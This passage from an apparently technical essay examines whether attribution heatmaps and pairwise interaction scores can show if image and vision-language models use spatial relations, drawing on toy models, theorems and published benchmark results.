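| C: both present | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
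| T: A on top | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| H: half a point for each | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) |

The last column separates R from C without artificial images, but it credits T's bottom slot, which T ignores. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) warns that some versions of Shapley values give scores to inputs that the model never uses, and favours a version with a single baseline input, as in the first two columns. None of the three columns separates R from H, although R checks the two slots together and H checks them separately.

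### Two maps for one output

A simpler remedy is to keep the empty baseline and compute a map for each image, always explaining the output "A above B". R's map is (1/2, 1/2) for the original image and (0, 0) for the swapped one, while C's map is (1/2, 1/2) for both, so comparing the two images' maps distinguishes the models.

Comparing the maps only works if both explain the same output. People usually explain the answer the model gave, which for the swapped image is "B above A", and then R's two maps look alike. The colours can also hide the difference. *Identifying Spatial Relations in Images using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), for example, scales each heatmap's colours from that image's lowest value to its highest. A real network rarely outputs exactly 0, so on such a scale the small scores for the swapped image could look as warm as the large scores for the original.

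Completeness limits this remedy in the same way as the last one. R's second map is empty because R outputs 0 for the swapped image, so that map adds nothing to what the output shows. T's map for the original image, (1, 0), does add information, because it shows that T needs only the top slot. But H has the same two maps as R, so comparing the maps can't show that a model checks both slots together.

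Rabold and colleagues wrote a program that uses scores to select a few important parts of the image, swaps them in pairs and runs the classifier on each altered image. A second program then looks for a logical rule that fits the results. For a classifier trained to detect a green square to the left of a blue one, it found exactly that rule. The evidence about the relation came from the classifier's responses to the swaps rather than from the scores.

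### Can a list of numbers contain a relation?

A map with one score per input has enough room for a relation, because a single real number can encode any amount of text in its decimal places. For example, a method could mark "A above B" by making the tenth digit of the first score odd.

Some explanation methods do something like this without anyone intending it. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) examines methods in which one network selects the inputs to reveal and a second network predicts the class from them. The paper proves that, when the classes are free of noise and there are at least as many inputs as classes, the first network can encode the class in its choice of a single input to reveal. In our example, it could reveal the top slot if A is above B and the bottom slot if B is above A. The second network would receive an A in both cases, but it could infer the order from which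 slot was revealed.

Ordinary saliency scores can also carry hidden information. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) finds this in tasks with logical rules, especially those built on "exactly one of the two". In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested it on photographs by keeping the 20% of patches with the highest scores and training a network to guess what was in the photograph from the positions of those patches alone. With scores from one gradient-based method, the network was right 13.4% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Some of this accuracy may have a harmless explanation, since patches arranged in the shape of a dog suggest a dog.

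The limit comes from how people read the map. They take each number as the contribution of one part, so (1/2, 1/2) only means that each slot contributed half. Reading the numbers any other way would require a key, and the key would have to explain the relation. Even a key would not help for R and C, because with an empty baseline the formulas return the same numbers for both models.

### The reader can see the image

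Another reply is that the map doesn't need to include the relation. It marks A and B, and the reader can see in the image that A is above B.

*Identifying Spatial Relations in Images using Convolutional Neural Networks* supports this view. The researchers slid a cover over each image and measured how much it affected the classifier's error. In an image of a television above a sofa, the heatmap was warm on the television and in the space between the two objects. The researchers concluded that the heatmaps reveal how the network learned the relation. The warm space is better evidence than the warm television, because a model that only checks which objects are present should not depend on the space between them. But that space did not matter in every image, and the heatmap does not show which object the network treated as the upper one.

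Tomaszewska and Biecek disagree in *Position* (2024). They point out that without the captions it would be hard to tell which relation those heatmaps illustrate. In their own example, two images show the same two triangles at different angles to each other. A model may correctly put the images in different classes because of the angle, but common heatmaps would highlight the two triangles in both. They also tested networks that estimate the distance to the nearest vehicle. One map highlighted the vehicle, but they note that a model that only distinguishes cars from planes could have produced a similar map.

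The order a reader sees in the map comes from the image and does not show that the model used it. A reader who looks at C's map also sees A above B, although C ignores the order. Real photographs show many relations at once. The cup may be above the plate, to its left, smaller than it and partly in shadow, and two highlighted patches do not show which of these the model used.

The reply fails most clearly when the model is wrong. Suppose a model says "a plate above a cup" about a photograph with the cup on top. The map highlights both objects, and the reader can see that the cup is above the plate. The model may have swapped the two objects, or it may have ignored their positions and guessed. Neither the map nor the photograph shows which happened.

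### The theorem on complete and linear methods

R and C are a single hand-made pair. The best-known general result, from Bilodeau and colleagues, concerns the simpler question of how the output responds when one input part changes a little.

Suppose a model $f$ has one input, with value 1 and baseline 0. Completeness fixes the input's score at $f(1) - f(0)$. In one model, the output rises steadily from 0 to 1/2 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and keeps rising beyond that. In another, the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls to 1/2 as the input reaches 1, and keeps falling beyond that. The input gets a score of 1/2 in both models, but increasing it slightly above 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

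The theorem turns this into a test. A user sees only the scores and must decide between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near the input, for example "rising" and "falling". Let specificity be the probability of correctly accepting the first description, and sensitivity the probability of correctly accepting the second, each for the model on which the user does worst. For every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients,

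$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A user who ignored the scores and flipped a coin would do just as well, with 1/2 for each.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the input part must vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the small neighbourhood of that value. Second, the possible models must include those that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and follow straight lines outside it. Large enough networks of a common type satisfy the second assumption. Adjusting the lines outside the neighbourhood can then give the score any desired value without changing the model's behaviour inside.

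The worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data but not on images.

The theorem implies less about relations than its reputation might suggest. It concerns small changes to one part of the input, and exchanging two objects is not such a change. A version for several parts describes the model near the input as a sum of separate functions, one for each part. A relation requires one part's effect to depend on another, and the descriptions this version compares never include that dependence. Our slots also don't meet the theorem's first assumption, because they have only three possible contents.

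The theorem and the example have the same form. As Bilodeau and colleagues note, any summary of a model will be the same for some pair of different models. They found pairs that share a summary but differ in exactly the behaviour the user wants to know about. R and C are such a pair for "above". This pair proves that a map can fail to show whether a model used the relation, but not that every map of every model must fail.

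What a map can show depends on what the reader already knows. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour that the prediction alone left open. They prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative when their depth is limited. Similarly, for the slots, a reader who knows that the model is either R or T can identify it from the map (1/2, 1/2), but the map adds nothing to the prediction for a reader deciding between R and C.

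Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that users define their question precisely and then query the model directly. In their example, reliably detecting whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels takes about 20,000 runs. But for R and C, one run on the swapped image is enough.

### Scores for groups of inputs

The theorems in *Sum-of-Parts* come closer to relations because they concern outputs that depend on several inputs together. You and colleagues ask how well one score per input can predict what happens when someone deletes parts of the input. For every possible set $D$ of deleted parts, they compare the drop in the output with the sum of the deleted parts' scores:

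$$\text{total error} = \sum_{D}\Big|\,f(x) - f(x \text{ without } D) - \sum_{i \in D}\phi_i\,\Big|$$

They study functions that multiply all their inputs. With two inputs, this is model R on the image (A, B), where each slot is either present or absent. Deleting either slot or both lowers the output by 1, so the total error is

$$|1 - \phi_{\text{top}}| + |1 - \phi_{\text{bottom}}| + |1 - \phi_{\text{top}} - \phi_{\text{bottom}}|$$

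The first two terms are zero only if both scores are 1, but then the scores add up to 2 and the third term is 1. No choice of scores brings the total below 1. The Shapley values (1/2, 1/2), the masking scores (1, 1) and even the scores (0, 1) all reach this minimum. By this measure, the methods that disagreed about $x_1 x_2$ in the earlier table are equally good, and none is exact.

You et al. calculated the smallest possible total error for products of up to 20 inputs and conjecture that it grows exponentially. In their fitted curve, each additional input multiplies the total error by about 1.94. Each additional input also doubles the number of sets to delete, so the average error per deletion hardly changes.

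Scoring the two slots as one group removes the error. If the group has a score of 1 and loses all of it when either slot is missing, the prediction is exact for every deletion. More generally, You and colleagues prove that a sum of $m$ products, each over a different set of inputs, needs at most $m$ groups for exact predictions. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a system will find those groups. When their own system learned groups for photographs, it misclassified 26.7% of the photographs, compared with 9.7% for the original network.

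Groups separate R from H, which looked identical in every map so far. H needs two groups with one slot each, because deleting one slot lowers its score by only half a point, while R needs a single group with both slots. The grouping therefore gives information about whether the model uses the two objects together. But C, like R, needs one group with a score of 1, because deleting parts of (A, B) affects both models in the same way. The group is also the same for "B above A" on the swapped image, since a group is an unordered set.

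## What happens when heatmaps are tested on spatial and logical relations?

We built models R and C to be indistinguishable, so they do not show how heatmaps perform on networks that have learned their rules from data. Heatmaps are harder to test on those networks, because usually nobody knows which rule a network has learned. Some researchers avoid this problem by training small networks on rules they chose themselves. Others test a large model on photographs with labelled objects and check whether the heatmap at least points from one object towards the other.

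### Rules about several objects

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, trained image classifiers on small black pictures with up to three white objects at random places: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. A rule determined each picture's label. Some rules involved one object, such as "answer 1 if there is a large box", and others involved several. Under one of these, the label depended on whether the large box was present if the small box was there, and on the letter if it was not. The researchers tested each network on new pictures with every combination of objects that the rule covered to confirm that it followed the rule, so they knew which objects a good heatmap should highlight.

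The tests covered ten methods, including Integrated Gradients and LRP. A map passed if its overlap with the right objects was more than half of the total area covered by the map and those objects. Most methods did reasonably well on average for rules about one object. For rules about several objects, no method passed on average, and networks with different rules produced similar maps. Some maps highlighted objects that the network ignored.

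These pictures do not test spatial relations, because no rule depended on where the objects were. The ideal map for "both boxes are present" would also be the ideal map for "the large box is above the small one". But a map can't show how two objects are related unless it marks both, and the methods often failed to mark both.

### Logic gates

Logic gates allow a stricter test because one can list every possible input. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* introduced such a test with nine datasets and 12 attribution methods. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) extended it to 21 datasets and 14 methods.

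In the simplest of the original datasets, each example is one of 256 possible rows of eight true-or-false values. Two of the values go into an AND gate, two into an OR gate and two into an XOR gate, which is true if exactly one of its inputs is true. Another gate combines the three results into the answer. The last two values don't affect the answer. Other datasets have three inputs per gate, four possible values per input, or gates of only one kind.

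The answer does not always depend on every input of a gate:

| Gate | Inputs needed when it is true | Inputs needed when it is false |
|---|---|---|
| AND | All of them | Any one false input |
| OR | Any one true input | All of them |
| XOR | All of them | All of them if none is true, otherwise two true ones |

Schwenke and Atzmueller trained small transformers and convolutional networks on these tasks and focused on those that answered every test case correctly. They counted a failure whenever an input needed for the answer scored below an irrelevant one. Every method failed often. The first column of numbers below gives the failure rates of five methods, averaged with equal weight on true and false answers. One of the five, GradCAM, weights the activations of a late layer by their gradients.

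| Method | Needed input scored below an irrelevant one | Retrained network's advantage over logic | Advantage over logic with informed guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 26.4% | 22.3 points | 14.0 points |
| SHAP | 45.2% | 38.7 points | 16.7 points |
| LRP | 46.0% | 32.4 points | 10.8 points |
| GradCAM | 46.5% | 52.2 points | 20.8 points |
| Attention | 48.1% | 28.8 points | 13.0 points |

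Some of these failures come from the network itself. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge that a network that always gives the right answer can still change its raw output slightly when an irrelevant input changes, in which case a score for that input describes the network correctly. Their failure rates therefore measure both how far the network departs from the rule and how far the scores depart from the network.

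All the methods had trouble with XOR. A small calculation shows one reason. We can write XOR as

$$f = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$$

with 1 for true, 0 for false and a baseline of 0 for both inputs. When both inputs are 1, adding the first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding the second lowers it to 0 again. Each input contributes +1 in one order and −1 in the other, so both Shapley values are 0, although the answer depends on both inputs. When $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0, the second input equals its baseline and again scores 0, although changing it would reverse the answer.

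If each slot always holds either A or B, Model C also computes an XOR. It ignores order and checks only whether A and B are both present, which is true when exactly one slot holds an A. Model R computes an AND, since it requires an A in the top slot and no A in the bottom slot. So a rule about presence can be harder to show on a heatmap than a rule about a relation.

Schwenke and Atzmueller expect XOR to be rare in photographs and think that most image classes consist of alternatives (OR) between combinations of parts (AND). "A above B" fits this pattern when the objects can be anywhere, because it is an OR over pairs of positions, where each pair requires A in one position AND B in a lower one. Integrated Gradients ranked best overall on the datasets that mixed AND and OR gates, but no method, including Integrated Gradients, captured all the needed inputs in any scenario.

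The last two columns of the table come from a test for hidden information. In each row of data, the researchers masked every input that scored no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant one. They then trained a new network on the masked rows, and it was much more accurate than deduction from the visible inputs should allow. Informed guessing explains some of this advantage, since an AND gate with several masked inputs is more likely to be false than true. Even when the comparison allowed for such guesses, the network was ahead by 4 to 21 points, depending on the method.

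The remaining information was in the pattern of the masks, which depended on the order of the scores. In about 6% of cases for SHAP and 31% for LRP, two rows had the same relevant inputs after masking, but the new network still assigned them to the two different classes that the original network had chosen. It could only have told them apart by the irrelevant inputs, some of which had been masked because of their scores.

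Swapping the inputs of a gate does not change its output, since "x and y" is the same as "y and x". The experiments therefore test whether scores reflect that several inputs matter together, but not whether they reflect each input's role. Testing for roles requires a relation in which the order of the inputs matters.

### Turning a heatmap into a compass

Tomaszewska and Biecek pointed out that early heatmaps for spatial relations in photographs were hard to match to a relation without their captions. In *CREG*, Tan, Feng and Du (2026) tried to measure the direction rather than judge it by eye. They gave a vision-language model photographs and asked questions such as "Where is the cup relative to the plate?", which the model had to answer with left, right, above or below. Here the plate is the reference object and the cup is the target. They then computed a heatmap for an answer and measured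 the direction of its scores from the plate.

The measurement puts a compass on the centre of the reference object, $(x_A, y_A)$. A patch at $(x, y)$ then has a direction and a distance:

$$\theta = \mathrm{atan2}(y_A - y,\; x - x_A), \qquad \rho = \sqrt{(x - x_A)^2 + (y - y_A)^2}$$

A direction of 0° is to the right and 90° is up. The compass has eight sectors of 45° each. With $r$ for the score of a patch, the share of sector $k$ is

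$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{\text{patches in sector } k} r\, e^{-\rho^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{\text{all patches}} r\, e^{-\rho^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

The exponential term gives distant patches less weight, and $\sigma$ is 1.2 times the distance between the two objects. The Direction Alignment Error is the angle between the middle of the strongest sector and the line from the reference to the target. It is 0° if the two directions match, 180° if they are opposite, and about 90° on average for random scores.

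The main test used Qwen2-VL-7B, an openly available model from 2024, and three sets of photographs. For a comparison without a model, Tan and colleagues also drew a map with equal scores inside the target's box and none elsewhere.

| Source of the scores | VSR (240 photographs) | COCO-Pairs (300) | VG-Spatial (296) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's box, filled evenly | 32.7° | 15.0° | 14.2° |
| Transformer Attribution | 61.1° | 49.4° | 49.2° |
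| RISE | 62.0° | 56.9° | 47.1° |
| GradCAM | 63.1° | 53.5° | 54.8° |
| Gradient times activation | 71.0° | 66.3° | 52.9° |
| Attention rollout | 74.8° | 76.1° | 72.0° |
| Integrated Gradients (60 photographs per set) | 75.3° | 79.1° | 90.7° |
| Random scores | 89.9° | 94.2° | 91.4° |

Transformer Attribution is a version of attention rollout that uses gradients to account for the answer. RISE covers random parts of the picture 150 times and credits the patches that were visible when the answer scored well. The version of gradient times activation used here compares the scores of two answers.

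The better heatmaps contain some information about direction. With Transformer Attribution on COCO-Pairs, the strongest sector was within 45° of the right direction for 62% of the photographs, compared with 26% for random scores. The evenly filled box still did better than the best method on each set, by 28° to 34°.

### What the comparison with the box proves

The comparison favours the box because the error measures how well a map points to the target, and the box marks where the target is. The widths of the sectors alone cause an average error of about 11°, so the box's error is close to the lowest possible on two of the sets. On VSR even the box is off by 32.7°, so some of the error there must come from the photographs or the compass rather than the attribution methods.

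A low error would not show that the model used the relation either. Tan and colleagues drew artificial heatmaps for 500 random arrangements of two objects. A single warm spot on the target gave an error of 11.5°, and equal spots on both objects gave 12.3°. They present this as evidence that the measure does not favour maps of the target alone. But it also means the measure can't distinguish a map that marks only the cup from one that marks both the cup and the plate. A model that found the cup and ignored the plate could therefore have a very low error.

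The compass also requires labels on the photograph that identify the reference object and give both objects' locations. A reader can tell from a well-aligned compass which object fills which role, but that information comes from the labels, not the heatmap.

A high error is just as hard to interpret. The heatmap may be inaccurate, the model may rely on other parts of the picture, such as the edge of a shelf, or the model may be wrong about the relation. Qwen2-VL-7B gave the right answer for only 41% to 55% of the photographs, depending on the set, while guessing would give about 25%. When the heatmap explained the answer that the model gave, the error of gradient times activation on COCO-Pairs was 46.6° for correct answers and 61.7° for wrong ones. Wrong answers thus account for part of the high error, but the error for correct answers was still far above the box's 15°.

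An earlier version of the paper gives another reason not to assume that a heatmap aligned with the target accurately shows what the model relies on. Tan and colleagues greyed out the sectors of the compass in order of their scores and measured how fast the model's confidence fell, compared with greying them out in random order. GradCAM did best on this test and Transformer Attribution did much worse, although Transformer Attribution pointed to the correct quadrant about twice as often.

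Tan and colleagues say that their results describe what current attribution methods reveal, and they do not conclude that the model lacks an internal representation of space.

### Explaining a different answer

Tan and colleagues next kept the photograph and question fixed and computed a heatmap for each of the four possible answers. They reasoned that if the maps reflected the relation in question, the compass should turn towards it. The compass pointed in the direction of the chosen answer 24.9% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

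A compass that turned at random would score 25%, but so would one that never moved, because its one direction would match one of the four answers. This compass hardly moved, since the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the compasses for opposite answers was only 0.004, on a scale where identical distributions score 0 and distributions with no overlap score at least 0.69. The heatmap for "above" was thus nearly the same as the heatmap for "below".

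The maps for two opposite answers look alike, which makes it hard to read the relation from a heatmap. The similarity is weaker evidence about whether the model distinguishes the two relations. If the cup is above the plate, the cup should raise the score for "above" and lower the score for "below". The evidence about both answers is then in the same place, and there may be nothing under the plate for the "below" map to highlight.

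The signs of attribution scores could distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it, but some methods discard them. The version of gradient times activation in this study computes attributions for the difference between two answers' scores, then takes their absolute values. Reversing the difference changes the sign of every gradient but none of the absolute values, so the map for "above rather than below" is identical to the map for "below rather than above", whatever the model has computed.

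### Moving the reference object

The compass did slightly better when centred away from the reference object, though it should have done worse if the scores were organised around that object. On COCO-Pairs, the error was 58.1° with the compass on the reference object, 54.0° at a random point and 49.0° at a point in the background. On VG-Spatial, the errors were 54.4°, 50.4° and 49.6°. When Tan and colleagues put the compass on the target, the error fell to 22.5° on both sets of photographs. This looks more like an artefact of the calculation than a finding, because the two values are identical and equal to exactly half the width of a sector.

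Even without that value, the test shows that the true reference has no advantage. But a heatmap that marks the target well points to it from any reference point, so the true reference would have no advantage even if the model had compared it with the target perfectly. The test therefore reveals more about what a heatmap can contain than about what the model did.

Moving the reference object is a better test, because it changes the relation while the target stays in place. In a controlled set of such images, the change of direction explained only about 1.3% of the variation in the compass. Most of the variation came from differences between the images.

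The earlier version of the paper also describes a test with 60 mirrored photographs. Mirroring turns "left of" into "right of" and should produce a mirrored compass, even if the heatmap only marks where the objects are. The correlation between the flipped photograph's compass and the mirrored original compass was −0.065, which is practically no agreement. Tan and colleagues took this as a sign that such models tie direction to fixed positions in the image. A simpler possibility is that the heatmaps did not reliably mark where the objects were, in which case they can't show how the model represents direction.

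### Better answers without better heatmaps

On VSR, Qwen2-VL-7B was most accurate when the correct answer was "left", at 74%, but an earlier analysis with gradient times activation found an error of 91.3° for that answer, no better than random scores. If heatmaps showed how a model judges relations, one might expect a lower error where the model is more accurate.

Newer models do not show a clear improvement either. Tan and colleagues compare the best method for each model, which is Transformer Attribution for the oldest one and GradCAM for the other two. Using GradCAM throughout makes the comparison fairer:

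| Model | VSR accuracy | VSR error | VG-Spatial accuracy | VG-Spatial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 55.4% | 63.1° | 41.9% | 54.8° |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.0% | 66.8° | 49.3% | 53.0° |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.7% | 69.5° | 53.4% | 51.3° |

Accuracy rose on both sets, while the error rose on one and fell slightly on the other. The changes in error are small compared with their uncertainty, which is about ±5° to ±7° for the newer models.

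Further training produced a larger contrast. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on 201 examples from COCO-Pairs in three ways. One penalised the model when its compass pointed away from the target. This raised accuracy on VSR from 55% to 74%, but the error hardly changed, from 61.1° to 61.7°. Another rewarded high scores on the target object. Accuracy rose to 75%, but the error also rose, to 70.0°. That is odd, because the reward should have brought the warm areas closer to where the compass measures them. Tan and colleagues describe these runs as limited probes, not polished training methods, so they are poor evidence that such training could never work. But they show that a model can become much better at answering spatial questions without any improvement in its heatmaps.

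### Exchanging the roles in the question

The closest test to a role-swapped pair keeps the photograph and swaps the two objects in the question. For example, "Where is the cup relative to the plate?" becomes "Where is the plate relative to the cup?", and the right answer changes from "above" to "below". The strongest sector of the compass moved by 98.5° on average, with a spread of 52.7°. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that the heatmaps respond somewhat to the question.

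The numbers are also close to what chance would produce. Two unrelated compasses with eight sectors would differ by 90° on average, with a standard deviation of about 55°, while a complete reversal would be a difference of 180°. A mixture in which half of the compasses reversed and half stayed still would also average 90°, but its standard deviation would be 90°, much larger than the reported spread. If 52.7° is the standard deviation, it would take about 150 pairs of questions to distinguish an average of 98.5° from 90° at 95% confidence. The appendix that reports the test doesn't give the number of pairs or name the attribution method.

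It also leaves open whether the compass moved to the new reference object, and the meaning of the result depends on this. Suppose the heatmap highlights the cup and the plate equally and does not change when the question changes. The strongest direction is up when measured from the plate and down when measured from the cup. A compass that moves with the reference would therefore turn by 180° even though no score changed, while one that stayed on the plate would not turn.

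Comparing the two heatmaps patch by patch would show whether the scores had changed, but a change would not show that the model had used the relation. A model that always highlights the first object in the question would also produce two different maps.

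## Do scores for pairs of inputs recover the relation?

A heatmap gives the cup one number and the plate another, but "above" involves both of them. An obvious remedy is a score for the two together. Let $v(S)$ again be the output when only the parts in the set $S$ are present. The pair score of parts 1 and 2 is

$$I_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset)$$

The score for a pair measures how much the effect of adding part 1 depends on whether part 2 is already there, and it is zero if the effect of adding both parts is the sum of their separate effects.

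Pair scores can reveal a dependence that heatmaps miss. In the XOR example with both inputs at 1, both Shapley values are 0, but the pair score is $0 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -2$.

Pair scores are less useful for recovering relations. For an image with A above B and an empty baseline, model R, which requires A on top and B below, gets $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. Model C, which ignores the order, has the same four outputs and so the same pair score. Model H, which adds half a point for each slot, gets $1 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 + 0 = 0$. The pair score therefore separates R from H, as grouping the slots did. But it doesn't separate R from C, because it only shows that the two slots matter jointly, and for C they matter jointly in either order.

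Using the swapped image as the baseline does not help much:

| Model | Pair score, empty baseline | Pair score, swapped image as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| R: A on top and B below | 1 | 1 |
| C: both present | 1 | 2 |
| T: A on top | 0 | 0 |
| H: half a point for each | 0 | 0 |

R and C now have different scores, but C, which ignores order, has the higher one. C outputs 1 for (A, B) and (B, A) and 0 for the mixtures (A, A) and (B, B), so its score is $1 - 0 - 0 + 1 = 2$. A high pair score is therefore not evidence that a model computes the relation, even when the baseline was chosen to reveal it.

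Two parts can also get a nonzero pair score because their effects overlap. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, discuss a film review containing the words "bad" and "awful". Suppose "bad" alone moves the sentiment score from 0 to −3, "awful" alone moves it to −4, and both together move it to −5. The pair score is $-5 + 3 + 4 + 0 = +2$, because the second word adds less than it would alone. They argue that people expect a negative number here. They use pair scores only to detect which parts interact, and then report $v(\text{both}) - v(\text{neither})$, which is −5. For R and C that number is again 1 in both cases.

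The result also depends on which output one explains. If a program answers "yes" whenever H's score exceeds 3/4, its answers match R's and have a pair score of 1, while H's score itself has a pair score of 0.

### Inputs with many parts

A real image has hundreds of parts, and the pair score of any two may depend on which others are present. Shapley interaction values average over these possibilities. One version, the Shapley–Taylor index, is

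$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \not\ni i,j} \frac{2}{d\binom{d-1}{|S|}}\big[v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S)\big]$$

where $d$ is the number of parts. Each part's ordinary Shapley value is its effect alone plus half of all its pair scores:

$$\phi_i = v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset) + \tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i} I_{ij}$$

For R this gives $0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = \tfrac12$ per slot, the same heatmap as before. The heatmap includes the joint effect but splits it between the slots.

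Integrated Hessians uses slopes instead. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, describe it as Integrated Gradients applied twice: the first pass gives each part a score, and the second divides that score among all the parts. For two different parts the result is

$$I_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 st\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + st(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,ds\,dt$$

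R is the product $a_1b_2$, so its mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere, and the average of $st$ is 1/4. The entries for $a_1$ with $b_2$ and for $b_2$ with $a_1$ are therefore 1/4 each. The other half of the output goes to the two slots individually, 1/4 each, although neither has any effect alone. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, call this leakage and show that the Shapley–Taylor index avoids it. They also note that Integrated Hessians fails on standard ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear and so have second derivatives of zero almost everywhere.

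C again gets the same scores as R, because neither factor of its extra term $b_1a_2$ changes between the baseline and the image.

### Pair scores with a direction

Both kinds of pair score are symmetric ($I_{ij} = I_{ji}$). The cup's score with the plate equals the plate's score with the cup, so the score cannot show which of them fills the upper role.

Some pair scores have a direction. Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2023) draw them as a graph with arrows in *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions*. In Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli's version, the score from part $j$ to part $i$ measures how much the presence of $j$ changes the attribution of $i$. With Shapley values, the scores in the two directions are always equal and add up to the Shapley–Taylor score. With Integrated Gradients, they can differ. For example, for the function $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$, the influence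 of $x_1$ on the attribution of $x_2$ is twice the influence in the other direction.

This asymmetry comes from the square, not from the objects' roles. R contains no square, so both directions get 1/2, and a detector for "B above A" gets the same numbers on the swapped image. Directed methods can also disagree about the same sentence. *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions* (2023) gives the example "you might not buy the ideas", which the language model BERT classified as negative. The paper's method gave a stronger positive influence from "might" to "not" than from "not" to "might", while Masoomi and colleagues' method gave negative scores in both directions. Interpreting the direction of influence as a role would require independent evidence that the model treats, say, the upper object as the one with more influence.

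### Models that compare two inputs

Pair scores fit most naturally with models like CLIP, which multiply an image's vector by a caption's vector to measure their similarity. For this reason, Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, argue that single scores are not enough to explain a similarity. In the simplest case, one matrix $W$ with columns $w_i$ converts both inputs:

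$$(Wx)\cdot(Wy) = \sum_{i,j}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_i\,y_j$$

Every term belongs to one part of the first input and one part of the second, so the similarity comes already divided into pairs.

Deep networks need an extra step. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, introduced BiLRP, which runs LRP separately for each of the $h$ numbers in the final vectors. If $R_{im}$ is the relevance of part $i$ of the first input for number $m$, and $R'_{jm}$ is the same for part $j$ of the second input, the pair score is

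$$R_{ij} = \sum_{m=1}^{h} R_{im}\,R'_{jm}$$

This takes $2h$ ordinary LRP runs and avoids tracking every pair of neurons. In ReLU networks without bias terms, the pair scores add up to the similarity.

For CLIP, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, begin with the pair score of a whole image $a$ and a whole caption $b$:

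$$f(a,b) - f(a',b) - f(a,b') + f(a',b')$$

The baselines are a black image $a'$ and a caption $b'$ made of filler tokens. Because $f$ is a dot product, this expression is the dot product of two changes: how far the image's vector moves from its baseline, and how far the caption's vector moves from its own. The method of Integrated Gradients can divide each change among the parts that caused it. If patch $i$ contributes the vector $p_i$ and word $j$ contributes the vector $q_j$, then

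$$\Big(\sum_i p_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_j q_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} p_i\cdot q_j$$

and $p_i \cdot q_j$ is the score for patch $i$ with word $j$. The result is a matrix with a heatmap of the image for every word and a score for every word at each patch. In practice, the researchers compute it from a late hidden layer instead of the raw input. By then the token at "dog" has taken in context from other tokens, so its scores may partly reflect other words.

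### Which word goes with which region

The matrix is good at matching words to objects. On photographs from the COCO dataset, the highest-scoring patch for an object's name was inside the object's box 79.0% of the time for the original CLIP, compared with 54.6% for the best of the simpler methods. The score between a word and its own object was positive 97.1% of the time. The score between a word and a different object mentioned in the caption was negative 65.6% of the time, so mismatches often reduce the similarity. Results varied widely between objects. In another CLIP model, an average of 92% of the positive score fell inside the right box for sheep, but only 7% for snowboards. About half of the worst failures involved scenes such as kitchens and sports courts, where the same things usually appear together.

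In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) compared single scores with pair scores. They combined four photographs into a grid and wrote captions that named the objects in one to four of them. The measure below is the share of the scores that match each word with the right photograph, and random scores would get 0.25. Their method, FIxLIP, estimates pair scores by masking patches and words. Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based method, gives single scores.

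| Method | Kind of score | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | Single | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | Single | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| FIxLIP with Shapley interactions | Pair | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Moeller and colleagues | Pair | 0.73 | 0.92 |

A single heatmap has to cover all four words at once, so its failure with four objects comes from its format, and we can learn little about CLIP from that failure. The pair scores add information by connecting "dog" to the dog and "tree" to the tree, but they leave open whether the dog is behind the tree.

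### "A dog behind a tree" and "a tree behind a dog"

Consider two imaginary models that compare captions with a photograph of a dog behind a tree. The first represents both image and caption as the plain sum dog + tree. The second binds each thing to its role with a tensor product, using role vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. Leaving out the score of the word "behind" itself, the matrices are:

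| Region and word | Plain sum, right caption | Plain sum, swapped caption | Binding, right caption | Binding, swapped caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog region, "dog" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tree region, "tree" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog region, "tree" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree region, "dog" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

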